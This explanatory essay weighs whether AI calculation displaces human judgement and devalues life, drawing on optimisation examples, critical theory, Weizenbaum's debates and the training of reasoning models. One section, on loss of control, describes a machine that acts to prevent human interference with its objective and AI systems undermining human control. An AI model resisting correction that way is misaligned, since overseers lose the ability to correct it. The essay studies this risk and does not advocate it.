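# Calculating machines and human judgement: does AI displace judgement, devalue human life and threaten humanity?

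## What is the worry about machines that calculate?

Computer systems now rank loan applicants, check insurance claims, work out government benefits and plan logistics. Many score the available options against a target and return the one with the highest score. Critics fear that as such systems spread through national and international affairs, they will gradually overrule human judgement. They also fear that human life will count for less, because a score includes only what somebody has put into it. Some critics expect the process to threaten humanity itself. Defenders answer that human judgement is often poor, and that people may live longer and better if the targets are well chosen.

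A good part of this quarrel is about words, so the words come first.

### The terms

Calculation, or computation, means producing an output from an input by a procedure that a machine can carry out. Adding a column of figures is calculation, and so is everything a language model does between receiving a question and producing a reply. This definition leaves open whether some calculation is also reasoning, which means drawing conclusions from grounds and revising them when the grounds change. A doctor reasons when she infers an infection from a fever and drops the idea after a blood test shows no sign of one.

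Judgement means deciding what matters in a particular case and what to do about it, and answering for the decision. The same doctor exercises judgement in deciding whether a frail patient of ninety should have an operation. Economists sometimes use the word more narrowly. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, in *Prediction Judgment and Complexity*, use it only for working out what each possible result of a risky action would be worth. Their definition leaves out answering for the decision, but it shows which part of the calculation a person supplies.

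The mathematics in question is that of optimisation, which means choosing the option that scores best on a stated objective, within stated limits. The objective is whatever quantity the system has to make as large or as small as possible. In its usual form the rule reads:

choose the action *a* that maximises the expected value of *U*(*a*)

Here *a* stands for any one of the available actions. *U*(*a*) is the score, or utility, that the action earns. Since an action can turn out in several ways, nobody knows the score in advance, and the rule therefore uses the expected value, which is the average of the possible scores, each weighted by its probability. Written out, following the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, it is a sum over the possible outcomes *o*:

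expected value of *U*(*a*) = Σ *P*(*o* given *a*) × *U*(*o*)

One multiplies each outcome's score by the probability of that outcome if *a* is the action, and adds up the results. "Maximise" means doing this for every action and choosing the one with the highest total.

The rule is much older than AI. In *If We Succeed*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell (2022) traces it through the mathematics of gambling to Aristotle's remark that "We deliberate not about ends, but about means". He notes that control engineers, statisticians, operations researchers and economists all use some version of it. AI adopted it as what Russell calls the standard model, in which people supply the objective and the machine works out how to achieve it. Choosing efficient means without asking whether the end is good is called instrumental rationality.

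### One ambulance, two sites

Suppose a district has one ambulance and two places to station it. Of every 1,000 emergency calls, 900 come from a town and 100 from an outlying village.

| | Wait in the town | Wait in the village | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site A | 6 minutes | 26 minutes | 8.0 minutes |
| Site B | 9 minutes | 12 minutes | 9.3 minutes |

The district's planners set the objective of minimising the average wait. In the formula, a call's score is minus the number of minutes the caller waits. The next call comes from the town with probability 0.9 and from the village with probability 0.1, so site A has an expected score of 0.9 × (−6) + 0.1 × (−26) = −8.0. The same calculation gives −9.3 for site B. The optimiser therefore picks A, which is the correct choice for that objective.

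The calculation includes no test of whether 26 minutes is an acceptable wait for someone in the village. That wait added 2.6 minutes to the average, and the saving in the town outweighed it. Compared with site B, site A saves 2,700 minutes of waiting in the town per thousand calls and adds 1,400 in the village, and the objective counts every minute equally, whoever is waiting. If a village minute counted for twice as much as a town minute, site B would score better.

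B also wins if harm grows more than in proportion to the wait. If the score is minus the square of the wait, for example, site A scores −100 and site B scores −87.3. Both ways of scoring rank a shorter wait above a longer one, but they send the ambulance to different places. This is a general feature of the method. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example about carrying an umbrella in which two utility scales rank the outcomes in the same order but lead to opposite choices. So someone has to decide how much better one result is than another, because telling the machine only which is better is not enough.

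Adding a limit on waiting time could fix this, but whoever chose the limit would have to answer the question about the village. If no caller may wait longer than 20 minutes, the optimiser excludes site A and returns B, but if the limit is 30 minutes, it returns A. Another program could compute the limit by trading village minutes against town minutes, but someone would have to choose that program's objective.

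Planners of real ambulance services know this problem. *Fairness over time in dynamic resource allocation with an application in Healthcare* (2021) describes the usual objective as efficiency, which most planners translate into some form of coverage, meaning roughly how many people an ambulance can reach quickly. Coverage still depends on what "quickly" means. Within 8 minutes, site A covers 90 per cent of the calls above and site B covers none; within 15 minutes, A still covers 90 per cent and B covers them all. According to *Equity in Stochastic Healthcare Facility Location* (2021), such models tend to place ambulances in densely populated areas and leave rural patients waiting longer. The same survey describes a proposal by Chanta and colleagues to balance coverage against fairness, using three measures of fairness that include the number of rural zones without cover and the greatest distance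 from an uncovered zone to its nearest station. A planner can optimise any of these measures, but must still judge which one is fair to the village.

A dispatcher who parks the ambulance by instinct also makes the village wait, perhaps without knowing how long. With the calculation, the dispatcher can at least see the effect of each choice. For example, a 20-minute limit adds three minutes to every wait in the town. Optimisation may well improve the decision. The critics object to calculative rationality, the further step of treating a decision as solved once someone has computed the best-scoring option.

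The average in the table at least included the village, and leaving it out would be worse. Russell (2014) observed in *Of myths and moonshine* that a system which optimises some variables and ignores others will often push the ignored ones to extreme values. If the planners had recorded only the town's calls, a site that left the village waiting for an hour would have scored as well as any other site with the same town time.

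### Four claims

The worry as people usually express it contains at least four claims:

1. Calculation is a different thing from judgement.
2. Calculation is displacing judgement in decisions that matter.
3. This displacement devalues human life.
4. The result is an existential threat to humanity.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, defines an existential risk as one that threatens to end Earth-originating intelligent life prematurely or to destroy, permanently and drastically, its potential for a desirable future. Extinction is only one of the four classes he lists. Humanity might also survive but stagnate permanently, reach a high level of technology in a hopelessly flawed form, or reach it without such flaws and later ruin its prospects. In an earlier paper, *Existential Risks*, Bostrom counts a life sentence in prison as a "terminal"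 outcome for an individual, alongside death, because it permanently cuts off the sort of life the person hoped for. An existential catastrophe can therefore leave everybody alive. On some accounts, it can also result from many smaller harms that add up, without any single decisive event. This is called accumulative risk.

The four claims are separate, and one can be true when another is false. Calculation may differ from judgement without displacing it, as when an accountant uses a spreadsheet. Machines could also displace human judgement without differing from it. If they judged as well as any minister and took over the decisions, people would still have lost their say. Nor does displacement have to devalue anyone. If the planners of the ambulance service adopt the squared wait as their objective and never review it, a machine has taken over the decision, but the village is better off than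 under the plain average. Lives can also be devalued without a machine, for example by an official who calculates by hand with the wrong formula.

The existential claim differs most from the others. A society might let calculation replace judgement and come to value lives less, then notice and correct this. That would be a serious wrong but not an existential catastrophe. Russell describes a future of "lotus eaters", in which machines manage the whole of civilisation and people grow steadily feebler. Humanity could lose its potential for good in this way even if the machines looked after every human life with great care.

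Each claim also needs a different kind of evidence. Whether calculation can amount to judgement is largely a philosophical question, though what machines prove able to do is relevant to it. One can observe displacement in offices and command posts. The claim that AI devalues human life requires an account of what it means to value a life, and the claim that it threatens humanity is a forecast. An argument that establishes one of these claims does not by itself establish the next.

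### Gill's editorial

Karamjit Gill (2016) brings several of these claims together in *Artificial super intelligence*, an editorial in *AI & Society*, the journal he edits. He takes his opening questions from a Cambridge symposium on the replacement of white-collar workers. He makes the difference claim when he says that the machine "thinks differently from a human being", which makes its reasoning hard to interpret. He raises displacement by asking which tasks people should not hand over to machines, and gives the example "should a machine turn off the life support system?" On the value of persons, he records a concern about growing reliance on measuring, monitoring and reporting at the expense of people's real rights and concerns. He places all these points within the debate on AI and existential risk.

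The editorial does not connect these points with an argument. It introduces an issue of a journal, and most of its claims are phrased as questions. Gill also includes the much calmer view of a writer named Boyd, who sees the right balance between people and automation as the central issue. Boyd's example is the jet aircraft, whose pilots had to learn what to leave to the automatic systems and what to do themselves.

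Gill's later editorials state the difference and displacement claims more firmly. In *From judgment to calculation*, a title that echoes the subtitle of computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum's 1976 book, Gill (2019) holds that human judgement finds coherence among conflicting possibilities and that this cannot be reduced to calculation. In *Prediction paradigm*, Gill (2020) writes that the danger has grown from the exclusion of the social to "the exclusion of the human itself". Neither editorial supplies the missing steps to an existential threat.

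In his 2016 editorial, Gill reports that machines that can form and carry out elaborate plans but lack self-awareness could be far more dangerous than mechanical copies of human minds. His source is *Is Artificial Intelligence Really an Existential Threat to Humanity?* (2015), a hostile review of Bostrom's book on superintelligence by Edward Moore Geist, a nuclear security researcher. Geist thought superintelligence practically impossible, and his low opinion of what machines could do has become outdated over the past decade. But he agreed with Bostrom that whether a machine is conscious has little to do with how much harm it can cause. Bostrom's example was a machine that experiences nothing and turns the whole earth into paperclips because its goal is to make as many as possible.

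Geist offers little argument for "far more dangerous", and the claim is open to dispute, since a machine with something like human feelings might bear grudges. The weaker claim, that a planner can do great damage without awareness, is secure enough, since the ambulance optimiser has no awareness and still leaves the village waiting 26 minutes.

### No rebellion required

The worry about calculation does not depend on a machine becoming conscious, resenting its makers and turning on them, as in popular accounts of dangerous AI. It does not even depend on a machine resisting its users, although researchers take that possibility seriously, and resistance does not require malice either. In Russell's explanation, people give a capable machine a fixed objective that leaves out something they care about, and the machine acts in advance to stop anyone from interfering. He writes that competent machines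 and imperfectly stated objectives are all it takes "to assure catastrophe". That is too strong as it stands, because people routinely state their objectives imperfectly and correct them afterwards, as the planners could with the ambulance. The argument therefore depends on machines that can prevent the correction.

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, distinguishes two kinds of loss of control. In "active" loss of control, AI systems behave in ways that undermine human control. In "passive" loss of control, people hand over important decisions and stop overseeing them, either because the decisions are too opaque, complex or fast to follow, or because people trust the systems and nobody requires them to check. The report connects this with research on automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output and miss errors that it does not flag.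 *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) lists competitive pressure as well as trust among the reasons for handing decisions over. Competition makes the problem harder, since a firm or an army may delegate against its own better judgement because a rival has done so. The 2026 edition of the report, as reported in heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, includes threats to human autonomy among the systemic risks of AI and cites early findings that dependence on AI tools weakens critical thinking.

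The worry about calculation is mostly about passive risk, and it applies even to machines that don't surpass people at everything. The futurist Roger Spitz (2026) argues that a system need only become better than people at handling complex situations for the relationship to change, because reliance then easily becomes dependence. Spitz calls the loss of human agency and choice "a concrete existential risk" and quotes Bostrom's definition in support. But that definition requires the loss to be both drastic and permanent, so a society that had handed over its decisions but could still take them back would not meet it.

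## Why did critics distrust calculation before modern AI?

The complaint that calculation displaces judgement is older than the computer. Sociologists and philosophers first made it about offices, factories and markets. In 1976 the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum made it about his own field, and his colleagues' replies contain most of the objections people still raise against it.

### Reason as a means

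In *Economy and Society*, published after his death in 1920, the German sociologist Max Weber distinguished instrumental rationality from value rationality. An instrumentally rational person weighs ends, means and side effects against one another, while a value-rational person does something because she believes it is right in itself, whether or not it is likely to succeed. For example, a witness is value-rational if she refuses to lie even though the truth will send her to prison.

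Weber's instrumental reasoner also compares his ends with one another, so he is less narrow than a planner who takes the objective as given. But Weber did not think that calculation, or any science, could prove that an ultimate end is worth having. Values can still enter a calculation. For example, the 20-minute limit on ambulance waits is a value-rational commitment if the planners keep it regardless of its effect on the average wait.

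Weber worried more about institutions. He described modern bureaucracy as deciding by calculable rules, without regard for persons. An official who decides this way does not favour his cousin, but he also makes no exception for a widow with an unusual case.

In *Eclipse of Reason* (1947), Max Horkheimer, who led the Frankfurt School of social theorists, used Weber's distinction to criticise modern thought. He argued that philosophers from Plato to Hegel had believed reason could discover which ends were worth pursuing, but that modern people increasingly used the word "reason" only for finding suitable means. If reason can only find means, no end is reasonable or unreasonable in itself, and anyone who objects to an end is only stating a different preference. Horkheimer complained that saying justice is better than injustice had come to sound as empty as saying red is more beautiful than blue.

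This goes a little too far. People who reason only about means can still criticise an end by showing that it rests on a false belief or undermines the person's other ends. But they have no argument against someone whose ends are consistent, well informed and cruel. Horkheimer wanted a kind of reason that could answer such a person. He thought nobody could simply return to Plato's conception of reason, but he never made clear what should replace it.

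In a passage quoted in *Wisdom and Machines* (Angus, 1979), Max Horkheimer and Theodor Adorno write that bourgeois society "makes the dissimilar comparable by reducing it to abstract quantities". Their model is the market, where prices put a coat and a week's rent on the same scale. They suggested that getting used to such comparisons leads people to treat whatever has no number as an illusion.

### Heidegger and Marcuse on technology

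Martin Heidegger looked for a cause more basic than the market. In "The Question Concerning Technology" (1954), he argued that technology is at bottom a way of seeing in which things appear only as stock to store, order and use on demand. He contrasted an old windmill, which turns when the wind happens to blow, with a power station on the Rhine, which makes the river a supplier of water pressure. He called this way of seeing *Ge-stell*, usually translated as "enframing", and thought it applied to people too. His example was a forester who walks the same paths as his grandfather but now works for the paper industry, whether he knows it or not. Heidegger also noted that people already spoke of "human resources".

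In a speech in his home town of Messkirch in 1955, Heidegger contrasted two kinds of thinking. Calculative thinking, which need not involve numbers, means planning, comparing prospects and working towards definite results. Meditative thinking means reflecting on the meaning of the things that occupy us. He said that people need both, but feared that they would one day recognise only the calculative kind. *The Ethical Significance of Gelassenheit in Martin Heidegger* (2026) applies this fear to social media algorithms, AI surveillance, recommendation systems and predictive analytics. It describes a danger beyond bias and opacity, that people who live among such systems may come to deal with the world only by calculating and predicting. This is a claim about human psychology, and Heidegger offered no way to test it.

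*The origin of one-dimensionality* (Lotz, 2026) traces how Herbert Marcuse, who studied with Heidegger before joining Horkheimer's institute, reworked his teacher's analysis of technology. In *One-Dimensional Man* (1964), Marcuse agreed that technical reason turns people into things to manage, but he looked for the cause in social and economic power. Efficiency always serves some purpose, and in a capitalist economy the owners largely set that purpose. Because the result looks technically necessary, workers who object to the pace of an assembly line seem irrational.

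The two diagnoses call for different remedies. Suppose an insurer uses a program to minimise payouts, and its customers then take over the firm and reset the program to maximise their own health. Heidegger would see little change, since the customers are still stock to be managed. For Marcuse the change would be large, though perhaps not large enough, because he thought domination was also built into the design of machines. Jürgen Habermas, a younger member of the Frankfurt School, doubted that a fundamentally different technology was possible. He wanted to stop technical reasoning from taking over questions that citizens should settle by discussion.

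### ELIZA and its users

Weizenbaum reached similar conclusions through a program he had written himself. He had fled Nazi Germany with his parents at thirteen, and had helped automate cheque processing for the Bank of America before he moved to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 1963. There he wrote ELIZA, which held typed conversations in English. According to *ELIZA Reinterpreted* (Shrager, 2024), he intended it as a platform for research into conversation between people and machines, including human interpretation and misinterpretation, and did not plan to invent the chatbot.

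ELIZA's best-known script, DOCTOR, parodied a therapist of the school of Carl Rogers, who encourages the client to do most of the talking. The program looked up every word of a sentence in a dictionary of keywords. It split the sentence by a rule attached to the highest-ranked keyword it found, and used the pieces to make a reply, usually a question. "Everybody" ranked above "I", because people who say "everybody" often have someone particular in mind. The program could therefore respond to a complaint about everybody by asking who in particular the user was thinking of. The user supplied all the knowledge, and Weizenbaum chose therapy because a therapist may "assume the pose of knowing almost nothing of the real world", as he explained in a paper quoted by Berry (2023) in *The Limits of Computation*.

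The reactions to ELIZA shocked Weizenbaum. According to the University of St Andrews' *Joseph Weizenbaum*, people wanted to talk to the program in private, therapists suggested automated therapy, and others believed that it had solved the problem of understanding natural language. Weizenbaum thought that no general solution to that problem was possible.

Weizenbaum concluded that most people know nothing about how computers work, so they explain a computer's feats by the only model they have, their own ability to think. He wrote that a very short exposure to ELIZA could induce "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". "Delusional" is a strong word for what he had seen, since a person can confide in a diary without believing that it listens. Weizenbaum reported anecdotes and did not measure what his users believed.

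The therapists' enthusiasm pointed to a view of therapy that a better explanation of the program would not correct. A therapist who thinks a program could do the work already sees therapy as processing information by rules. Weizenbaum thought the computer had "merely reinforced and amplified" older pressures towards a mechanical image of human beings.

### Deciding, choosing and the landmines

Joseph Weizenbaum's book *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) separates deciding from choosing. The Social Science Research Council's page on the book explains that deciding is a computational activity that someone can ultimately program. Choosing is the product of judgement, which can include emotions and other non-mathematical factors. In the ambulance example, the program decides on site A, but the planners made a choice, whether they noticed or not, when they set it to count every minute equally.

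Weizenbaum feared that people would keep making decisions but forget that anyone had made them. In a 1972 article he warned that no human would be responsible any longer for "what the machine says", so others would have no basis for challenging it. He called the spread of this attitude into every part of life the "imperialism of instrumental reason".

His example came from the Vietnam War. According to the University of St Andrews' *Computer Power and Human Reason*, scientists tried to stop the carpet bombing but did not feel that moral opposition was enough, so they suggested the widespread use of landmines instead. The story fits the summer of 1966, when the Jason group, scientists who advised the Pentagon, judged the bombing of North Vietnam ineffective and recommended a barrier of mines and electronic sensors.

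People who say that a bombing campaign is wrong object to the policy, but if they argue instead that it does not work, they object only to the means and invite the question of what would work better. The scientists answered that question, and their protest against the bombing became a proposal to use mines. In their defence, an official who ignores a moral appeal may read a technical study, and the technical argument would have been worth making if the mines had replaced the bombs and killed fewer people. But the bombing went on, and the air force used the sensors to find targets for it. Weizenbaum quoted the philosopher Hannah Arendt's verdict on the makers of American policy, who "did not judge; they calculated".

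### What computers ought not to do

Weizenbaum's book is easily mistaken for a prediction that computers will never think, but he pointed out in *A Response to John McCarthy* (1976) that he had set no upper limit on how intelligent a machine might become. He granted that computers could make judicial decisions and psychiatric judgements, and that some of these might be correct. He thought the limits on their use were, in a phrase that Angus quotes, "ultimately statable only in terms of oughts". The University of St Andrews' *What computers shouldn't do* lists law cases, psychotherapy and battlefield planning as tasks he would have kept from computers.

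He did not always limit himself to the moral claim. The geneticist Joshua Lederberg (1976), who reviewed the book, found in it a prophecy that computers will never emulate human creative imagination to any significant degree. The moral claim does not depend on that prophecy being true.

However, Weizenbaum makes that claim in a weaker and a stronger form. In one passage he writes that since nobody yet knows how to make computers wise, "we ought not now to give computers tasks that demand wisdom". The word "now" allows for a future machine that is wise. In another passage he makes no such exception, writing that computers reach even correct decisions "always and necessarily on bases no human being should be willing to accept". He argued for the stronger form on the ground that a computer learns about the world differently from a human being, so its intelligence must remain alien in some human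 affairs.

John McCarthy, who named artificial intelligence and worked on it at Stanford, disagreed. In *Reply to Weizenbaum's Reply and Challenge to a Debate* (1976), he pointed to people who can neither see nor hear yet develop views of the world surprisingly similar to other people's. Their example shows that a large difference in experience need not produce an alien mind, although the comparison is imperfect because they are still human and live among others. Today's language models learn from a huge amount of human writing, which makes it even harder to say how alien they must be.

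The two men also argued about psychotherapy by computer. McCarthy saw no objection to a program that cured people. Weizenbaum replied that lobotomy also "cures" certain disorders, and asked what the patient lost in the process. McCarthy answered that if lobotomy destroys essential parts of a personality, it does not cure anyone. Weizenbaum also feared that patients treated by a machine would learn to see themselves as mere objects.

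McCarthy counted the damage done by machine therapy as part of its result, so a proper test of the treatment would detect it. Weizenbaum thought the therapy would also damage a whole culture's image of what it means to be human, which a trial that counted recovered patients would miss. He presented this as a belief and accepted that others might not share it. Researchers could investigate whether machine therapy changes how patients see themselves.

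### The hostile reviews

McCarthy reviewed Weizenbaum's book for *Physics Today* in January 1977. In *Book-review complaint*, the physicist Daniel Greenberger (1977) protested that the magazine had let "the wolf tend the sheep", since the book severely criticises McCarthy's work. McCarthy's draft had also taken some cheap shots, tying the book to the new left and to academic politics, but he offered to drop or reword these remarks once Weizenbaum objected. In the draft, McCarthy also misread the book, listing as one of its main points that computers cannot reason as powerfully as humans.

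McCarthy's questions were better than his insinuations. Weizenbaum had called certain lines of research obscene, and McCarthy asked for a definition and how "a poor AI graduate student" could be sure of not doing such research. He also asked how anyone could apply the principle of exempting life from "the madness of treating everything as an object" to research on recombinant DNA. The biologists themselves had apparently worried about a more definite danger, the escape of an infectious organism from the laboratory.

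Weizenbaum had suggested in the book that opponents of such research should not even need to give a reason. This annoyed Bruce Buchanan, another Stanford computer scientist, more than anything else in it. In *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he answered that scientists who give no reasons for halting research cannot expect informed decisions from the public. He also reduced the book to a short argument, which in slightly simpler words runs:

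1. It is wrong to cause others to treat people as less than whole persons.
2. Computers can never fully understand human problems, because no language can describe every aspect of human experience.
3. Therefore it is wrong to make computers deal with human affairs.

Buchanan doubted that the first premise was easy to apply, because it is sometimes desirable to treat people as anonymous, as in voting. He added that the argument, taken to extremes, implies that the worst human decision-maker is better qualified than the best program anyone could ever write.

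According to a note on Lederberg's archived copy of his review, the *New York Times* accepted it but apparently never printed it. Lederberg found it difficult to discuss policy with someone who categorically rejected instrumental reason in human affairs. Weizenbaum expected governments to use speech recognition, for example, for snooping. Lederberg agreed that it might make large-scale wiretapping irresistible, but added that it could free millions of office workers from transcribing other people's words. Choosing between these prospects requires comparing them. Weizenbaum partly conceded this when he told McCarthy that there was nothing anti-technological in seeking to reduce the costs of technology that "we deem too high", since judging a cost too high means weighing it against something else.

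Lederberg also attacked the book's historical argument. Weizenbaum feared that a mechanical picture of the mind would justify treating people as machines. Lederberg replied that the most savage tyrannies had been certain that a special life force existed, and had merely thought that one people or creed had more than its share of it. But he conceded that compassion and judgement rest on a lifetime's experience of being human, and that people must not neglect their responsibility for moral decisions.

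Angus admired the book but found other gaps in it. Weizenbaum traces the power of the computer metaphor to human decisions but does not explain why people make those decisions, whereas Horkheimer and Adorno at least proposed a cause. He also does not make clear what judgement is, apart from whatever calculation leaves out. More than forty years later, Sarasin (2022) still found the argument backward-looking, sweeping and contradictory.

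McCarthy replied to the criticism about the war that when the Defense Department puts wrong assumptions into a program and gets wrong answers, one should criticise the assumptions rather than rationality. He was right about bad data, but his reply is less adequate when the objective is at fault, because the calculation will not reveal that. Recognising a faulty objective takes another kind of thinking, which Horkheimer complained people had stopped regarding as reason.

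### From factories to neural networks

Recent authors have applied these arguments to machine learning. In *Artificial intelligence, calculative reason, and technical domination*, Niclas Rautenberg (2026) takes from Edmund Husserl, Heidegger's teacher, the idea that technology is a tool for turning the world into mathematics. He then uses Heidegger to argue that AI both expresses and serves a thirst for domination, which reduces human beings to "stock" for others to control, compute and exploit. But he thinks that Husserl and Heidegger cannot account for AI's place in society, so he turns to Marcuse and the connection between calculative reason and capitalist production. He concludes that technology is inherently political and therefore needs a political response, even from academics.

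*The Metaphysics We Train* (Shakeri, 2026) also draws on Heidegger and discusses the engineering of AI. Hubert Dreyfus, an earlier Heideggerian critic, often doubted that AI would work, and Shakeri accepts that Dreyfus turned out to be partly wrong. Shakeri instead asks what a machine is doing when it performs a task successfully.

One of his examples is softmax, a formula inside the transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models. As the network processes a piece of text, it scores how relevant each word is to the others. Softmax turns the scores *s* into weights:

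weight of word *j* = exp(*s*ⱼ) / Σ exp(*s*ₖ)

The sum runs over all the words *k*, so the weights add up to 1. If three words score 2, 1 and 0, their weights are about 67, 24 and 9 per cent. If the top score rises from 2 to 3, the middle word's weight falls to 11 per cent, although its score has not changed. Shakeri sees a parallel with a world in which nothing has significance in itself and everything has to compete on one scale.

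He offers this as an interpretation and does not claim the network shares a human way of being. Even so, the parallel proves little, because the weights are internal quantities, very different from the values a text may discuss, and a network that uses them can still write a good essay on why two values cannot easily be compared. Neuroscientists have described a similar process in the brain, where the activity of neighbouring cells scales down each cell's response.

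Shakeri's distinction between uncertainty and ambiguity is more useful. A model can be 60 per cent confident in one interpretation and 40 per cent in another. Shakeri argues that it cannot recognise that some situations demand commitment rather than a probability, or that optimising is sometimes the wrong response, because it lacks what Heidegger called care. This is partly too strong, since a language model will readily discuss whether an objective is bad. His claim that nothing is at stake for the model in its answer survives this objection, and it is close to the philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith's contrast between reckoning and judgement.

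### Which uses are harmful?

Shakeri also holds that methods for making models fairer remain within enframing, because they improve calculation but leave its primacy unchallenged. Suppose a bank corrects a model that wrongly rejected applicants from poor districts. On Shakeri's analysis, nothing fundamental has changed, though an applicant who now gets a loan would see a difference. The example illustrates the most serious objection to the whole tradition, which is that condemning all technology alike gives no way to tell which uses are harmful.

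Heidegger, who had joined the Nazi party in 1933, said in a 1949 lecture that mechanised agriculture was in essence the same as the manufacture of corpses in the extermination camps. Anyone who sees the same essence in both has lost sight of what was wrong with the camps.

Heidegger's defenders can answer that he never asked people to give up machines. In the Messkirch speech he recommended *Gelassenheit*, or "releasement", which means using technical devices while remaining free to let go of them. But this advice does not help a health ministry choose between two devices. Marcuse and Rautenberg offer more because they ask who sets the objective and who gains from it. Asking who gains can still miss some failures, since a public ambulance service with no owners to enrich can neglect a village.

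Weizenbaum came closer to a usable rule when he opposed computer systems that substitute for "interpersonal respect, understanding, and love" and urged people to renounce projects with "irreversible and not entirely foreseeable side effects". Buchanan objected that almost any research interesting enough to apply in the next century would have unforeseeable side effects. Buchanan found a better criterion elsewhere in Weizenbaum's book, though Weizenbaum gives it only indirectly: a competent manager understands the basis for a program's decisions and remains able and willing to override it.

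This test separates one use from another. It also addresses Weizenbaum's worry that society had come to depend on systems that their users no longer understood. But it is harder to pass today than in 1976, because nobody can fully trace how a large neural network arrives at its output. Shakeri notes that even elaborate methods of looking inside provide only fragmentary glimpses. Taken literally, the test would stop managers from relying on much of the AI they now use.

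## Is computation different from reasoning?

Weizenbaum saw no way to set a limit on a computer's intelligence, but other critics think there is one. They believe that machines only compute, and that no amount of computation becomes the reasoning that people do. If they are right, anyone who hands a hard decision to a machine replaces reasoning with computation, however good the machine's record looks.

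### Belief ahead of the data

In *Theory Is All You Need*, the management scholars Felin and Holweg (2024) make the best case that computation differs from reasoning. They accept that computers are devices for turning inputs into outputs, but reject the old idea that minds are too. A language model learns from a vast body of text which words tend to go together, and it answers by producing likely words. Felin and Holweg conclude that it can only restate what people have already written. They argue that people start with a theory of what causes what, and use it to decide which facts to look for.

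A child hears roughly 20,000 words a day, or 36.5 million in five years. A language model of early 2024 learned from about 13 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The child learns from far less language, which is good evidence that children and machines learn differently, but two learners can acquire the same ability in different ways.

Felin and Holweg's central idea is "data-belief asymmetry", which arises when someone believes something without support from the available data, or even against them. On the usual account of rationality, the strength of a belief should match the evidence for it, and psychologists mostly treat this asymmetry as a bias. Felin and Holweg argue that new knowledge depends on it, because a belief that the data do not yet support can lead someone to produce the missing data.

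Felin and Holweg use heavier-than-air flight as their example. In 1888 the scientist Joseph LeConte pointed out that no flying bird weighed more than 50 pounds and that the largest birds cannot fly, and he concluded that a flying machine was impossible. Lord Kelvin, the leading British physicist, agreed. The German pioneer Otto Lilienthal died in a gliding accident in 1896, and Samuel Langley's machine failed in public nine weeks before the Wright brothers flew in 1903. Felin and Holweg say that anyone who based their beliefs on this record would have given up, but Wilbur Wright described himself as "afflicted with the belief that flight is possible".

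The brothers divided the task into the problems of lift, propulsion and steering. To solve the first, they built a wind tunnel and measured the lift of small wings of different shapes at different angles. They found that some of Lilienthal's figures were too high. They also studied how birds hold their wings in a turn, whereas LeConte had looked at how much birds weigh. Each side's theory determined which evidence it took from birds.

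Felin and Holweg admit that they chose the Wright brothers because their belief in flight turned out to be correct. Inventors of perpetual motion machines also defy the evidence, and they fail. Langley believed in flight too, so belief alone cannot explain why the Wrights succeeded and he did not. It is also doubtful that the brothers defied the data. Lilienthal had made some two thousand glides before the one that killed him, and LeConte's evidence from birds showed only what muscle can lift. The Wrights had a better theory of which facts were relevant. Felin and Holweg could restate their claim to say that people can work out which data matter and collect them, while a machine is limited to the data it receives.

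### A language model in 1633

Felin and Holweg also imagine a language model trained on everything written by 1633, the year of Galileo's trial. Most of those texts put the earth at the centre of the universe. They argue that the model would call Galileo deluded, because its only measure of truth is how often a claim appears. It would be more likely to endorse the astrology of the astronomer Tycho Brahe.

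This assumes that a model gives whichever answer is most common in its texts. But the texts available in 1633 also included Johannes Kepler's tables of 1627, which put the sun at the centre and predicted the planets' positions far better than earlier tables. A system that compared predictions with observations would have had good reason to conclude, as Galileo did, that the earth moves.

Researchers can now begin to find out what a model would do. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) lists several models whose training text stops at dates between 1875 and 1930. *Domain Adaptation and Reasoning Frameworks in Language Models* (2026) comes closer to the thought experiment, with a model trained only on texts from an earth-centred view of the universe. The model occasionally produced statements about a moving earth, but fewer after extra training on earth-centred astronomy. The paper does not count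 these fragments as reasoning towards Galileo's view. This does not settle the question, because the model had only 110 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), while the largest of the historical models has 13 billion.

### Hobbes and Turing

The English philosopher Thomas Hobbes held the opposite view, that reasoning is computation. In *Leviathan* (1651), he wrote that reason is "nothing but reckoning", by which he meant adding and subtracting the consequences of names. He later gave the example of a man who sees something far off and has the idea of a body. As it comes nearer, the man sees it move by itself and adds "living", and when he hears it speak he adds "rational". The three ideas together make up the idea of a human being.

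Hobbes's account fits deduction best. It explains little about where good names and definitions come from, and the Wrights' achievement was largely to find the right terms in which to state the problem.

In "Computing Machinery and Intelligence" (1950), Alan Turing answered several objections to thinking machines, including one from Ada Lovelace. She had written in 1843 that Charles Babbage's planned Analytical Engine could not originate anything and could do only what people knew how to order it to do. Felin and Holweg's more recent argument resembles hers. Turing replied to Lovelace, "Machines take me by surprise with great frequency." He thought her objection rested on the false assumption that a mind which knows a fact immediately knows all its consequences. Mathematicians, for example, have to work out what follows from their axioms.

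Another objection was that a machine cannot think unless it has feelings and knows what it has done. Turing replied that nobody can check this directly in another person either, and that people usually follow the polite convention that everyone thinks. His reply shows that behaviour is the only evidence of thinking available from outside, but not that thinking consists only of behaviour.

Turing also proposed to build a simple "child machine" and educate it, partly by rewards and punishments. Developers now do something similar.

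### How a reasoning model works

A present-day reasoning model is a language model with further training in solving problems step by step. Developers first run trillions of tokens through a neural network, which assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Training then adjusts the network to raise the probability of the token that did come next, usually by reducing a penalty of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gave to that token. The penalty falls from 1.39 to 0.69 when *p* rises from 0.25 to 0.5. To write an answer, the network picks a likely token, adds it to the text and repeats the process with the longer text.

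Even this stage can reward more than mimicry, because a network will predict the answer to an unfamiliar sum better if it can calculate it.

*Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!* (Kempt and Lavie, 2026) describes the later stages of training, which often begin with worked solutions written by people. The model learns from these to set out its steps. The next stage is reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward. Developers set problems whose answers a program can check, such as a calculation with a known result or a piece of code that has to pass tests. If the model succeeds in 4 of 16 attempts at a problem, its average score is 0.25. In one common scheme, each success then counts as 1 − 0.25 = 0.75 and each failure as 0 − 0.25 = −0.25. Training makes the choices in the successful attempts more likely and those in the failures less likely. Where no program can check an answer, developers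 often use a second network that predicts which answers people would prefer.

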